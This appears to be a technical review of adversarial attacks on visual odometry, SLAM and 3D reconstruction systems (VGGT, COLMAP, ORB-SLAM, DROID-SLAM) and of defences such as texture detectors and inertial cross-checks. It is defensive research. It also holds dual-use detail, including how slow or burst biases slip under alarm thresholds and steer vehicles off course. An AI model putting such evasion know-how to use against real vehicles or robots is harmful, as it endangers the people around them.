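*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, published in August 2026 by Song, Luo and colleagues at Hong Kong Baptist University, attacks VGGT by perturbing digital images. Ordinary PGD can also fool VGGT, but it must be rerun for each new set of images, whereas the paper's trained generator needs only one pass. The generator's attention layers connect all the images, so it can coordinate the perturbations across them.

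The training objective concerns the point cloud $\hat P$ that VGGT outputs for the altered images:

$$L_{adv} = \frac{1}{|\hat P|}\sum_{p \in \hat P} \lVert p \rVert_2$$

Training lowers this average distance from the origin, so the reconstructed scene collapses towards a single point. Further terms penalise visible changes to the images and perturbations above a set limit. The generator trained first on single photographs and then on groups of 2 to 10 images from seven 3D datasets, which took about 20 days on one graphics card.

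The table gives the distance between the point clouds VGGT produces from clean and from altered images, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. CO3D, which shows single objects from many sides, was also part of the training data, but LLFF was not.

| Attack | CO3D, 8 images | CO3D, 25 images | LLFF, 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.982 |
| One fixed pattern for all images | 0.671 | 0.659 | 1.043 |
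| PGD, 20 steps | 1.958 | 2.000 | 1.925 |
| Generator, one pass | 2.011 | 2.047 | 1.910 |

A fixed pattern had about as little effect as random noise. The generator was roughly as strong as PGD. It was not the strongest attack on LLFF with 25 images, although the paper states that it was strongest in every setting. The generator's main advantage is speed, as it takes 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene and PGD takes 25 to 200 seconds.

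The evidence on pose is much more limited. Song, Luo and colleagues trained the generator only on the point cloud, then checked the depth maps and camera poses. They report that both got significantly worse and attribute this to the layers that all of VGGT's outputs share. The pose results, averaged over 100 CO3D scenes with eight images each, are shown only in a plot.

A large point-cloud distance does not necessarily mean a large pose error. If the attack shrank the points and the distances between cameras by the same factor, the point-cloud distance would be large, but the path would show no error after scale alignment. A system that joins stretches of video by matching their scale would also undo most of the shrinkage. The attack would cause drift only if it changed the rotations or shrank different parts of the path by different amounts, and the published figures do not separate these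 cases.

The main experiments attack only VGGT. The LLFF results show that the generator works on unfamiliar scenes, but they are no evidence that its perturbations would fool DUSt3R or MASt3R.

The attack suits ordered frames better than the kaleidoscopic disc does in one respect, because working odometry systems use VGGT as a component and also feed it groups of images. Adding images did not weaken the full attack. Without the layers that connect the images, it weakened as their number grew, and with 32 images VGGT recovered a fragmented but recognisable scene. Views that do not share a coordinated perturbation therefore give some protection.

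On a live feed, however, the attacker would have to wait for the whole group of frames before altering the first one. A frame in the overlap between two stretches would also need one perturbation that works in both. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) runs MASt3R-SLAM and VGGT-SLAM on ordered frames, but with disturbances such as cracked lenses and dropped frames, not optimised attacks.

### A checkerboard in the corner of every photograph

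Classical structure-from-motion recovers camera poses from photographs in any order. COLMAP matches distinctive points between the images, then applies RANSAC and bundle adjustment. Many programs that build 3D models start from COLMAP's poses, so two groups attacked COLMAP in 2026 to spoil the resulting models.

Wadekar, Bachina and colleagues (2026) present *PatchPoison* as protection for people who do not want others to turn their published photographs into 3D models. The attack adds a small checkerboard to the same corner of every image. SIFT, COLMAP's point detector, responds strongly to the checkerboard's corners, and the matcher pairs them across all images with high confidence. Because the checkerboard sits at the same pixels in every image, these matches imply no motion, which conflicts with the rest of the scene.

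How serious the conflict is depends on the camera's motion. If $x$ and $x'$ are the directions in which two cameras see the same point, a correct match satisfies

$$x'^{\top} [t]_\times R \, x = 0,$$

where $[t]_\times$ is the matrix that computes the cross product with $t$. For the checkerboard, $x' = x$. If the camera moved without turning, $R$ is the identity, and the equation holds for every $t$, because $t \times x$ is always perpendicular to $x$. The checkerboard then looks like an object infinitely far away and contradicts nothing. Once the camera turns, its points count as evidence that it did not.

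Most of the tests used NeRF-Synthetic, a set of rendered objects seen from all around, where the rotation between views is large. A checkerboard of 12 by 12 pixels, which covers less than 0.03% of an 800 by 800 image, lowered the similarity between the finished 3D model's renderings and the input images from 0.969 to 0.793, on a scale where 1 means identical. Larger patches, up to 200 pixels wide, had little additional effect. Checkerboard squares one or two pixels wide had almost no effect, and squares four pixels wide had a strong one. Altering 5% of the images had no effect, 25% gave uneven results, and 50% was as effective as altering all of them.

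Wadekar and colleagues measured only rendering quality, so that the poses were wrong is inferred from how the attack works. The attack was weaker on real photographs, where a patch 2% as wide as the image left the similarity at 0.923. They expect that models such as DUSt3R, which do not match separate points, may resist the attack, but they did not test this.

For a moving camera, the equivalent would be a mark on the lens or an overlay in the video feed, which would act like the windscreen patch that Ranjan and colleagues proposed. A checkerboard this small would probably have little effect on ORB-SLAM3, because that system spreads its points over the image and its detector finds no corners where the squares meet.

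### Making the views disagree

The second attack removes correct matches instead of adding false ones. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *PoInit-of-View*, alter some of the photographs so that the same point in the scene has different edges in different images. With $G$ as the brightness gradient, $R_i$ as an untouched image and $A_j$ as an altered one, they maximise

$$L_{CVI} = \lVert G(R_i) - G(A_j) \rVert_1 .$$

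SIFT describes each point by the image gradients around it, so altering the images can stop descriptions of the same point from matching. An attacker can't get gradients for optimisation from COLMAP, so the researchers built their own 3D model of the scene from the images and optimised the attack against that, using PGD with a limit of 16 grey levels per pixel. They altered 60% of the images.

On Tanks and Temples, a set of real scenes, the attack reduced the share of images that COLMAP registered from 93.5% to 24.3%, while random noise reduced it only to 91.2%. In the Auditorium scene, 7 of 298 cameras remained. But the reprojection error, which measures how well the points fit the images, was lower than before the attack, so a system monitoring only this error would have missed the failure.

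The supplement to *PoInit-of-View* repeats the test with learned matchers in place of SIFT.

| Matching method | Images registered, clean → altered | 3D points in millions, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 93.5% → 24.3% | 3.07 → 0.41 |
| SuperPoint with SuperGlue | 95.8% → 46.7% | 3.32 → 1.05 |
| LoFTR | 96.6% → 54.9% | 3.45 → 1.22 |

The learned matchers were affected less but still lost about half of the images. The attack did not target them, so an attack optimised against one of them might do more damage.

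Wang, Xing and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, which is doubtful because their signal-to-noise ratio of 27.8 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 10 grey levels per pixel. The attack had a limited effect when the limit on pixel changes was small and became much stronger above 12 grey levels. JPEG compression of the altered images removed part of the effect. It roughly tripled the number of registered images, but that number stayed below half of what it was for clean images.

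They also offer a proof that the reconstruction must fail once the disagreement passes a threshold. Let $m$ be the number of image pairs that the reconstruction cannot do without, $N$ the number of points per image, $p$ the chance that a point still finds its match, and $\epsilon$ a constant. The claimed bound is

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \ge 1 - m\,e^{-\epsilon^2 N p / 2}.$$

A stronger attack lowers $p$, which moves the right-hand side towards $1 - m$. This is zero or less, so the bound gives no information when the attack is strongest. The proof bounds the probability of unusually few matches, but it needs to bound the probability of unusually many. A simpler proof uses Markov's inequality. On average $Np$ matches survive, so the probability that at least $k$ survive is at most $Np/k$, which goes to zero with $p$. The experiments support the threshold itself, since the full attack reached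 0.28 against a predicted 0.26.

This attack works even with hundreds of views, as in the Auditorium scene, whereas the kaleidoscopic disc depends on having only a few. The matching it disrupts is also similar to what feature-based odometry does between frames. It would probably make odometry lose tracking, because the altered frames yield too few matches to compute any pose. However, it is hard to use against a live camera, because the attacker needs images of the whole scene to build the 3D model and then a separate perturbation for each altered frame. An attacker who can edit a recorded video before software processes it can do both.

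## Learned and geometric pipelines under the same disturbance

No published study appears to have tested the same optimised attack on both a learned and a geometric odometry system, or to have optimised an attack against DROID-SLAM, DPVO or MASt3R-SLAM. Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked only TartanVO, while Chen and colleagues, Xu, Deng and colleagues and Ebine and colleagues attacked only systems with hand-built matching.

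The attack by Wang, Xing and colleagues on COLMAP, in 3D reconstruction, comes closest to testing learned and geometric pipelines under the same disturbance. Learned matchers lost fewer images than COLMAP's hand-built matcher, but the attack targeted the image gradients that the hand-built matcher relies on.

Any attack shared by learned and geometric pipelines will suit one better than the other. Repeated dots exploit the way FAST corners match, while gradient-based attacks need a differentiable system. If someone optimised a poster against DROID-SLAM and then tested it on ORB-SLAM3, the result would measure how well the poster transfers, and Ranjan and colleagues' flow patches barely transferred to classical methods. A fair test would fit a separate attack to each system, with the same wall, route and camera. Until someone runs it, the comparison rests on an attack on a mixed system, studies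 of weather and lens damage, and an experiment that moved learned parts into a geometric pipeline.

### A learned detector in front of a geometric back end

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues attacked GCN-SLAM, which gets its points and descriptors from a neural network, GCNv2, and uses ORB-SLAM2 for tracking, mapping, relocalisation and loop closure. The attacker knows nothing about GCNv2 and uses a public image classifier, InceptionResNetV2, as a substitute. The attack is one FGSM step of strength $\varepsilon$, chosen to increase the classifier's loss, which does not involve motion.

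The tests used five indoor TUM sequences recorded with a camera that also measures depth. Each cell of the table gives the average position error and the share of frames for which the system found no pose.

| Sequence | Clean | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | $\varepsilon = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.21 m, 0% | 0.30 m, 76% | 0.39 m, 76% | 0.72 m, 77% |
| floor | 0.33 m, 14% | 0.35 m, 15% | 0.47 m, 27% | 0.67 m, 45% |
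| desk | 0.02 m, 0% | 0.03 m, 0% | 0.04 m, 0% | 0.14 m, 0% |
| desk2 | 0.04 m, 0% | 0.06 m, 0% | 0.07 m, 1% | 0.97 m, 96% |
| room | 0.16 m, 0% | 0.52 m, 0% | 0.63 m, 39% | 0.67 m, 39% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels, three times the strongest change in the targeted attacks on SC-Depth. At 0.005, about one grey level, only the "floor" sequence lost additional frames, and it lost a fraction of a percent.

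On "360" and "room", the share of lost frames jumps once as the attack gets stronger, then hardly changes. This suggests that each recording has one weak stretch where tracking breaks and never recovers. On "room", the system found no pose for the last 521 frames. The position error understates this failure because Gkeka and colleagues gave every lost frame the pose of the last tracked one. On "360", the camera mostly turns, so the frozen position stays fairly close to the true one even though the heading is useless.

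On "room" at 0.05, the error more than tripled even though the system tracked every frame, so a geometric back end can also drift without losing tracking.

The attack probably does not exploit anything specific to learned detectors. Perturbations from two other classifiers, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, had much the same effect, as one would expect if any strong noise did the damage. The experiments include neither random noise of the same size nor a run of plain ORB-SLAM2 on the same images. Gkeka and colleagues' explanation is that the perturbation, which differs in every frame, scatters the detected points and fills blank areas with new ones, but ordinary noise would do that too.

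The results also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to attack strength. When the attack covered only the objects in view, the system lost 92% of the frames on "desk2" at strength 0.005 and none at 0.05. Given the same images, DXSLAM, another system with learned features, lost 52% of the frames on "room" when the images were clean, 16% at strength 0.05 and 97% at 0.10. A weak attack cannot really have improved tracking, so results must differ widely between single runs, but the paper doesn't report the spread.

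Two variants require less effort from the attacker. One perturbed a frame only if the system had taken longer than usual to process the previous frame, a sign of difficulty. On "room", this variant perturbed 39% of the frames and caused an error of 0.61 m, compared with 0.63 m when every frame was attacked, but the attacker has to observe the victim's processing times. The other variant perturbed the depth images, and the system then failed to estimate any poses. This attack doesn't apply to odometry with one ordinary camera, which has no depth input.

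### The same noise, rain and fog for three systems

Studies of natural image damage run learned and geometric systems on the same images. The damage is not designed to deceive either system, so these studies test something different from an adversarial attack.

Thomas and colleagues made 115 damaged versions of KITTI route 00 and ran ORB-SLAM2, DPVO and DROID-SLAM on them without retuning. Thirteen effects, such as noise, blur and compression, are applied without using the depth of the scene. Seven others, such as fog and rain, depend on it, and three combine two effects. Each has five levels of severity.

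DPVO and DROID-SLAM returned a path in every recorded run. ORB-SLAM2 did so in 62 of 101, and in none of the runs with Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow, even at the mildest level recorded. Thomas and colleagues attribute these failures to ORB-SLAM2's use of one kind of feature for every task. When noise makes the corners it detects unstable, tracking fails, and so does relocalisation, which needs the same corners.

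The two learned systems often had path errors above 100 m under the depth-dependent and combined effects. Not all of this error came from the damage, because both systems already had large errors on clean KITTI routes. ORB-SLAM2 had by far the lowest median error on those clean routes, but it was the only system that often stopped on damaged images.

Which learned system had the lower error depended on the type of disturbance. DPVO did better in 30 of 43 comparisons with flat effects, while DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 with depth-dependent effects and 14 of 15 with combined ones. On real recordings from the 4Seasons dataset, DROID-SLAM's error was 16.4 m lower in rain and 5.2 m lower in winter weather, as the simulations had suggested, but DPVO's was 10.9 m lower in the evening, which they had not suggested. Simulated disturbances are thus only a rough guide to real ones, and surely a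 worse guide to the effect of an adversarially optimised poster.

The study has one run per condition on a single route. More severe damage did not always produce a larger error. DROID-SLAM's error under simulated rain fell from 111.9 m at the mildest level to 87.9 m at the strongest.

### A cracked lens as a test of false points

*SLAM Adversarial Lab*, by Hefny, Dantu and Ko, covers more systems, but its "adversarial" conditions are weather, dirty or broken lenses, and poor video links. It expresses their severity in physical units, such as fog visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour. It tests seven systems, but never all on the same recording, and ORB-SLAM3 used two cameras or a depth camera while most of the learned systems used one ordinary camera.

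On a short TUM recording of a desk, the errors at the most severe level were as follows.

| System and input | Clean | Dirty lens | Cracked lens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3, depth camera | 1.0 cm | 6.0 cm | 17.1 cm | 17.7 cm |
| MASt3R-SLAM, one camera | 1.7 cm | 2.2 cm | 8.8 cm | 10.5 cm |
| DROID-SLAM, one camera | 11.4 cm | 12.1 cm | 10.9 cm | 9.7 cm |

A crack resembles the windscreen patch that Ranjan and colleagues proposed, though it is accidental. Its edges stay at the same pixels while the scene moves, so they produce false points that are consistent with one another. This is probably the closest published comparison to a test of one patch on both a geometric system and DROID-SLAM. The crack multiplied ORB-SLAM3's error by 17 but did not increase DROID-SLAM's. DROID-SLAM's clean error was larger, at 11 cm, but an increase of 16 cm like ORB-SLAM3's would still have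 been visible.

The sensors may explain part of the gap. The camera in this recording mostly slides without turning, so a single-camera system can treat the fixed points as very distant, as with PatchPoison's checkerboard. ORB-SLAM3 also had depth readings, which put the same pixels on a nearby desk, so the crack contradicted its other data. Running every system on one camera, with a recording that has more rotation, would settle the matter. MASt3R-SLAM's fivefold increase already shows that the same false points can harm learned systems.

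For the outdoor test, the lab turned 200 frames of KITTI route 07 into foggy night scenes. On the clean frames, ORB-SLAM3's error was 0.13 m, against 0.27 m for GigaSLAM and 1.10 m for S3PO-GS, two learned systems that build maps from coloured 3D Gaussians. In the fog, ORB-SLAM3's error was 0.21 m at 50 m visibility and 30.26 m at 20 m, and it lost tracking at 10 m. The learned systems never lost tracking, and at 10 m GigaSLAM's error was 3.2 m and S3PO-GS's was 8.5 m.

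Hefny and colleagues then searched for the point of failure, defined as an error above 1.5 m, by repeatedly halving the interval between a severity that passed and one that failed. They did this for only two combinations of system and disturbance, both of which had already failed. For ORB-SLAM3 in night fog, the error was 0.304 m at 24 m visibility and 28.255 m at 21 m. For Photo-SLAM, which tracks corners much as ORB-SLAM3 does, the failure point was between 45% and 47% of frames dropped. Halving reliably finds a single boundary only if the error keeps rising with severity, and DROID-SLAM's behaviour in the simulated rain shows that it may not.

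The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results for ORB-SLAM. In one, it did well in rain on KITTI, with an error of 0.17 m at 200 mm/h, but in the other it often returned no estimate. Both results may be right, because the first benchmark used two cameras and 20 seconds of driving, while the second used one camera and a much longer route.

### Why some systems stop and others continue

Cioffi and Scaramuzza provide evidence that learning itself does not cause the pattern these results suggest, in which geometric systems fail openly and learned ones fail silently. They replaced ORB-SLAM3's descriptor matching with DROID-SLAM's flow network, which predicts where each point has moved, and matched each point to the nearest corner within two pixels of the prediction. They left the rest of ORB-SLAM3 unchanged, including its rule for deciding when tracking is lost.

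Two of their drone recordings have a 0.1-second gap where the hardware dropped two frames. Every version of ORB-SLAM3, with or without learned parts, lost tracking there. DROID-SLAM, DPVO and DPV-SLAM continued because they initialize each new pose by assuming constant camera velocity and keep that estimate when there are no usable matches. Whether a system stops therefore depends on how its back end handles a lack of matches, which an engineer can change without retraining.

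Learned systems sometimes stop. *VGGT-Long* (2025) reports that MASt3R-SLAM stalled on KITTI after about 100 frames, roughly ten seconds of driving. Geometric systems can also fail silently, as ORB-SLAM3 did in the fog when it returned a path that was 30 m off.

The effect of a disturbance depends on its type as well as on the system. Noise and fog remove good points, so a system that counts its points can detect the loss. A hostile pattern adds false points, which keeps the count high. In AoR's tests on the indoor robot and on recorded drives, the geometric systems lost tracking in 10 of 50 cases and returned a less accurate path in the other 40. An operator who relied on loss of tracking as an alarm would have missed those 40 attacks.

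Learned systems can accept false matches about as easily as geometric ones. *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (2026) compared five systems on video shot straight down from aircraft, with no attack. MASt3R-SLAM was the most accurate on the real drone flights, but in simulated footage of Venice it treated two images as the same place when the cameras were 191 m apart. About 20% of the points matched, above its threshold of 10%. Planting similar patterns in two places would raise that share further, as it does in ORB-SLAM.

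The study also found that completing a run did not ensure an accurate trajectory. On two of its collections, the height error exceeded 100 m in 29 of 34 completed runs, including several with low horizontal error.

### Which failure is worse for a vehicle

A wrong pose without warning is usually worse than lost tracking, because the controller acts on it. Suppose a drone flies at 5 m/s down the middle of a corridor 2 m wide, and an attack adds a constant yaw error of 0.1° per frame. By the growth law for constant yaw error, the drone is a metre off course after 83 frames, so it reaches the wall in 2.8 seconds without any onboard software detecting a fault. If the system had lost tracking, the drone could have braked or switched to another sensor within a few frames.

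This assumes the vehicle has a fallback. A small indoor drone without satellite positioning may depend on the camera even to hover. The robot in Xu, Deng and colleagues' relocalisation attack took about 12 seconds to find its position again, and a drone moving at 5 m/s would cover 60 m in that time. The researchers point out that a car slowing down to relocalise could cause a rear-end collision.

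Systems that keep estimating their pose through a gap do better when the gap is short. Assuming constant velocity is often good enough over a tenth of a second, and a racing drone that stopped estimating its position whenever two frames went missing would crash more often than one that extrapolated. Extrapolation becomes dangerous when a system continues it for seconds and reports the result with the same apparent certainty as a measured pose. Thomas and colleagues argue that a tracker should therefore output a signal of how far its pose can be trusted, one that developers have tested against actual drift.

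An attacker would choose a target based on the goal. Blinding a system that reports tracking failure can stop a delivery robot, but steering the robot into a wall requires a system that keeps producing poses.

### Which learned part helps

Cioffi and Scaramuzza built their hybrid to find out why learned systems cope better with dark, blurred and low-texture scenes. The cause could be the learned matching, the confidence the network assigns to each match, or the recurrent design, which feeds the corrected geometry back into the network for another round.

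On TartanAir, plain ORB-SLAM3 finished 8 of 15 sequences, while a version that differed only in using learned matching finished all 15, with an average error of 0.48 m. ORB-SLAM3 searches for each point in a small window around its predicted position, and points fall outside that window when the camera accelerates sharply. The flow network works without this prediction.

On ten racing-drone recordings from UZH-FPV, plain ORB-SLAM3 succeeded on four and the version with learned matching on five. A third version used the network's confidence to weight each match in bundle adjustment, and ignored matches with a confidence below 0.3 when it created new map points. It produced a usable path on all ten, although two had to end at the missing frames. None of the three versions uses the recurrent loop of DROID-SLAM and DPVO, but the third beat both systems on this dataset. Cioffi and Scaramuzza conclude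 that the robustness comes from learned matching and confidence and does not require the recurrent design.

These tests covered only natural difficulty, not adversarial input. The flow network remained confident in dark and textureless regions where descriptors fail. That confidence helps when the flow is correct but could become a weakness under attack.

### Could confidence weights discount a patch?

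Confidence weights could probably reduce the error from some adversarial patterns. In one TartanAir sequence, the network's confidence dropped sharply on dense vegetation with repeating texture, and weighting the matches by confidence cut the error from 0.98 m to 0.45 m. In an underwater sequence with fish and swaying plants, the weights reduced the error by a third. The same network might assign low confidence to AoR's near-identical dots.

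A moving picture such as Ebine and colleagues' video is a harder case because every match on it can be correct. Confidence measures only whether the network has found the right pixel, not whether the surface at that pixel is stationary. The network learned to distinguish moving surfaces from stationary ones only as far as its training footage required.

The effect of a weight is easy to calculate for a camera that can only turn. Let $s$ be the share of points on the patch, $w_p$ their average confidence and $w_r$ the average confidence of the rest. In a weighted least-squares fit the patch's effective share is

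$$s' = \frac{s\,w_p}{s\,w_p + (1-s)\,w_r}.$$

The patch in the earlier example covered 22% of the image, produced 2 pixels of false flow and caused a yaw error of 0.066° per frame. If the network assigns a confidence of 0.3 to the patch and 0.9 to the rest of the scene, the patch's share of the total weight falls to 8.6% and the yaw error to 0.026° per frame. Over the 45 m flight, this soft weighting reduces the drift from 7 m to about 2.7 m.

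If the confidences are reversed, because the patch is richly textured and the rest of the view is a blank wall, the effective share rises to 46%. The error is then 0.138° per frame and the drift about 14 m, so the weights make the attack twice as strong.

An attacker with access to the network could aim for this second case, because the same network produces the flow and the confidence, and one optimisation can push the flow sideways while raising the confidence. Thomas and colleagues note that developers train these confidence weights only indirectly, through the accuracy of the final pose, and never check them as probabilities that the path is right. Cioffi and Scaramuzza's third version would be harder to fool than DROID-SLAM in one respect, because it also runs ORB-SLAM3's hard outlier test after weighting. But once the patch has the larger effective share, the test is likely to reject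 the scene instead.

### Attacked-to-clean ratios across studies

Dividing the error under attack by the clean error seems to put all the attacks on one scale. The table gives this ratio for the attacks with both errors reported.

| Study and target | Area changed | Attacker's access | Error measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues, SC-Depth | Whole image, up to 4 grey levels | Full | Rotation per frame | 18.5 |
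| Chawla and colleagues, same attack | Whole image, up to 4 grey levels | Full | Translation per frame | 4.8 |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues, TartanVO in simulation | 22% | Full | Gap at the end of 10 m | 2.4 |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues, TartanVO on recorded flights | 8.8% | Full | Gap at the end of 1.56 m | 1.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, DynaSLAM on KITTI 07 | About 1.4% per patch | Partial | Position error over the path | 7.1 |
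| Chen and colleagues, ORB-SLAM3 on a robot | Not reported | Partial | Position error over the path | 4.6 |
| Gkeka and colleagues, GCN-SLAM, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | Whole image, up to about 26 grey levels | None | Position error, lost frames frozen | 1.4 to 3.9 |

The rows are not a ranking of attacks or systems. The first two come from one experiment on the same images, and they differ almost fourfold because one measures rotation and the other translation. Chawla and colleagues could also give each pair of frames its own perturbation, which is not possible with a poster.

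The choice of measure can change a ratio even more than that. If a system has random yaw errors with a typical size of 0.1° per frame, and an attack adds a constant bias of 0.1°, the typical rotation error per frame rises from 0.10° to 0.14°, a ratio of 1.4. The sideways position error after 270 frames of straight flight rises about fourteenfold.

The ratios depend just as much on the clean error in the denominator. For the cracked lens, DROID-SLAM's ratio would be below 1 and ORB-SLAM3's would be 17, although their errors with the crack were 11 and 17 cm. A large clean error makes a system look robust in such a table, which partly explains TartanVO's low ratios.

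Coverage doesn't help order the rows either. AoR's small patches had a larger ratio than the large ones against TartanVO, but the two attacks exploit different parts of the software. The way Chen and colleagues pasted in their patches may itself have added errors.

The table omits two strong attacks. Ebine and colleagues use a stationary camera, so the clean error is close to zero and dividing by it would give an enormous or meaningless ratio. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* reports the share of camera pairs that a model gets right, which cannot be converted into a ratio of errors.

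## Checks that limit drift under attack

A slow, consistent bias causes the most drift, and a defence that checks only for large or sudden errors can miss it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, lists anomaly detection, cross-sensor checks and robust state estimation among the protections for motion estimation. Researchers have tried versions of all three on odometry and SLAM, but seldom against this kind of bias.

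### Trusting dense texture less

Chen and colleagues built a defence against their own posters. The dots hidden in such a poster give it much denser texture than the objects around it. To bring this out, the software computes Weber's local descriptor, which adds up the relative brightness differences between a pixel $x_c$ and its neighbours $x_i$:

$$\xi(x_c) = \arctan\left(\sum_i \frac{x_i - x_c}{x_c}\right)$$

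One check computes a texture value for each pixel. It subtracts the pixel's brightness from that of each of its eight neighbours, divides each difference by the pixel's brightness, adds the results and takes the arctangent of the sum. The value is zero on an evenly painted wall. If a pixel has a brightness of 50 and its eight neighbours have 60, the sum is 1.6 and the value is 58°. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, then processes the resulting texture image. It rebuilds ordinary texture well and unusual texture badly, so a large difference between input and output marks a region as suspect. To save time, the software concentrates on places where an attack is likely, such as roadsides and buildings.

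In 100 real driving scenes, the detector caught 36 of 38 attacks and raised no false alarm in the 62 clean scenes, some of which contained legitimate billboards. With only 62 clean scenes, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

After an alarm, the system changes how it computes the camera's pose. Each point gets a reliability $r_j$, and its squared reprojection error $E$ enters the optimisation as

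$$\left(\frac{r_j}{\mu}\right)^2 \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\mu}{r_j}\right)^2 E\right),$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that the defender sets. Chen and colleagues write that $r_j$ rises with the density of the surrounding points, which would favour the poster. They also write that the optimisation should favour points from sparser regions, so the definition of $r_j$ is probably a slip.

The table gives the position error in metres without the attack, with the attack, and with both the attack and the defence. The robot's errors without the attack come from a separate set of runs.

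| Recording | ORB-SLAM2 | ORB-SLAM3 |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI route 07 | 3.31 → 20.39 → 3.36 | 3.37 → 14.50 → 4.15 |
| 4Seasons, countryside | 5.27 → 26.03 → 5.25 | 3.22 → 11.59 → 3.67 |
| Complex Urban | 10.73 → 34.94 → 12.61 | 9.30 → 31.05 → 12.89 |
| Robot, corridor | 2.15 → tracking lost → 3.10 | 1.52 → 7.64 → 4.77 |
| Robot, library | 2.93 → 5.26 → 3.52 | 2.59 → 10.31 → 5.79 |

On the driving datasets, the defence removed most of the error that the attacks added. It was less effective for ORB-SLAM3 on the robot, where the error was still two to three times its level without an attack. The defence also eliminated all tracking losses, but it helped SVO Pro little indoors. In the library, SVO Pro's error fell only from 10.05 to 9.32 m.

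The optimisation step handles large mismatches better than a slow bias. A point's influence on the pose is proportional to the derivative of its term, $1/(1 + (\mu/r_j)^2 E)$. For a distrusted point with $\mu/r_j = 2$, a repeated dot that puts it 10 pixels off reduces its weight to 0.0025, so it has little effect on the pose. A slowly moving pattern that puts it a tenth of a pixel off leaves its weight at 0.96, almost the same as a trusted point's. Ordinary ORB-SLAM3 has a similar weakness. Its error thresholds and reduced weights for large errors lessen the effect of slowly drifting feature matches but cannot eliminate it, according to *Edge-Enabled VIO with Long-Tracked Features for High-Accuracy Low-Altitude IoT Navigation* (2025).

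The detector depends on the poster having unusual texture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use machine learning to generate patches that look more like legitimate surroundings. They say the defence can keep learning from new attacks, but they tested it only against their own attacks. An attacker may not need dense texture, since a moving video with a seventh as many corners as the densest one pushed ORB-SLAM3's estimate about as far. *Detection Defenses* (2023) calls such defences "an empty promise" against patches that attack optical flow in its subtitle.

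### Comparing the camera with an inertial sensor

An inertial sensor combines a gyroscope, which measures rotation, with an accelerometer, which measures changes in velocity. A poster or a projected video affects neither, so a large gap between the camera's estimate and the inertial one suggests an attack or a fault. As defenses against their projected-video attack, Ebine and colleagues propose adding an inertial sensor or a laser scanner (LiDAR) and removing moving objects from the image. They did not test these defenses, and they note that a laser scanner's weight makes it a poor fit for drones.

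The nearest working example protects a LiDAR system. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, attack such a system by firing false laser returns at it, then defend it with a check called ISD-SLAM. The check computes

$$D = w_{\text{ori}} E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}} E_{\text{speed}},$$

where the two errors measure how far the SLAM estimate departs from the inertial one in direction and in speed. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the SLAM output and navigates by its inertial sensors until the attack ends, then restarts SLAM. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the check caught 97% of the attacks. The attacks made the error rise sharply, so the results do not cover a slow bias. Nagata and colleagues add that the weights are hard to set for a route that the developers do not know in advance.

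*Attack Detection and Countermeasures for Autonomous Navigation*, a patent application by Arafin and Kornegay (2024), checks a camera's motion estimate against an inertial one. In its example, an attacker replays old images to both cameras of a stereo pair for 20 frames. Comparing the two estimates directly would cause many false alarms, because the inertial estimate drifts too. The inventors therefore train a small neural network to predict the normal drift between the estimates, and raise an alarm when the prediction error crosses a threshold. They expect to detect an attack within 10 seconds. But the network updates itself with the camera's own poses, so it could learn to treat a slowly growing bias as normal drift. According to the application, skilled attackers on satellite positioning start with small changes to avoid detection.

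### How much bias a threshold lets through

Suppose a check compares the yaw from the camera with the yaw from the gyroscope over a window of $W$ seconds, and raises an alarm when they differ by more than $\tau$ radians. A constant bias of $b_s$ radians per second creates a gap of $b_s W$, so the check misses any bias up to

$$b_s = \frac{\tau}{W}.$$

At speed $v$, this bias causes a sideways error of $v b_s t^2/2$ after $t$ seconds, by the growth law for constant yaw errors. If an error of $e$ metres is harmful, the attacker needs

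$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\,e\,W}{v\,\tau}}.$$

The table applies the formula to a drone flying at 5 m/s that hits a wall if it is 1 m off course, and to a car travelling at 50 km/h. Nagata and colleagues cite 0.29 m as an error that can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

| Alarm threshold | Largest hidden bias per frame, at 30 frames per second | Drone, 1 m | Car, 0.29 m |
|---|---|---|---|
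| 0.1° in one frame | 0.1° | 2.8 s | 0.9 s |
| 1° in 1 second | 0.033° | 4.8 s | 1.5 s |
| 1° in 10 seconds | 0.0033° | 15.1 s | 4.9 s |

Longer windows appear to help a lot, but an attacker who knows the window length can use a burst instead of a constant bias. If the attack turns the estimated heading by 1° at once and then holds that error, the gap stays at the threshold for the 10-second window, and the car is 0.29 m off course after 1.2 seconds, compared with 4.9 seconds under a constant bias. Adding the one-frame check delays the attacker by only a fraction of a second, because the turn can be spread over ten frames.

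A smaller $\tau$ limits both kinds of attack, but the gyroscope's own drift sets a minimum for the threshold. If the gyroscope drifts by 0.01° per second, the threshold for a 10-second window must be at least 0.1°, or the system would raise alarms on clean routes. At that minimum, a constant bias would take the drone 1 m off course in about 48 seconds, after 240 m of flight. This drift is too slow to matter in a short corridor but could matter on a long inspection flight.

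An attack on the camera can also corrupt the gyroscope readings used to check it. Systems that fuse the two sensors usually estimate the gyroscope's error by comparing it with the camera, so a steady false rotation caused by a poster looks like gyroscope error. The software might then adjust the gyroscope readings to match the false rotation. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) describes a similar weakness in satellite positioning, where false positions go undetected if they stay within the range of the vehicle's own estimate. To protect the gyroscope readings, a cross-check could use a preflight calibration and cap how far the software may adjust it.

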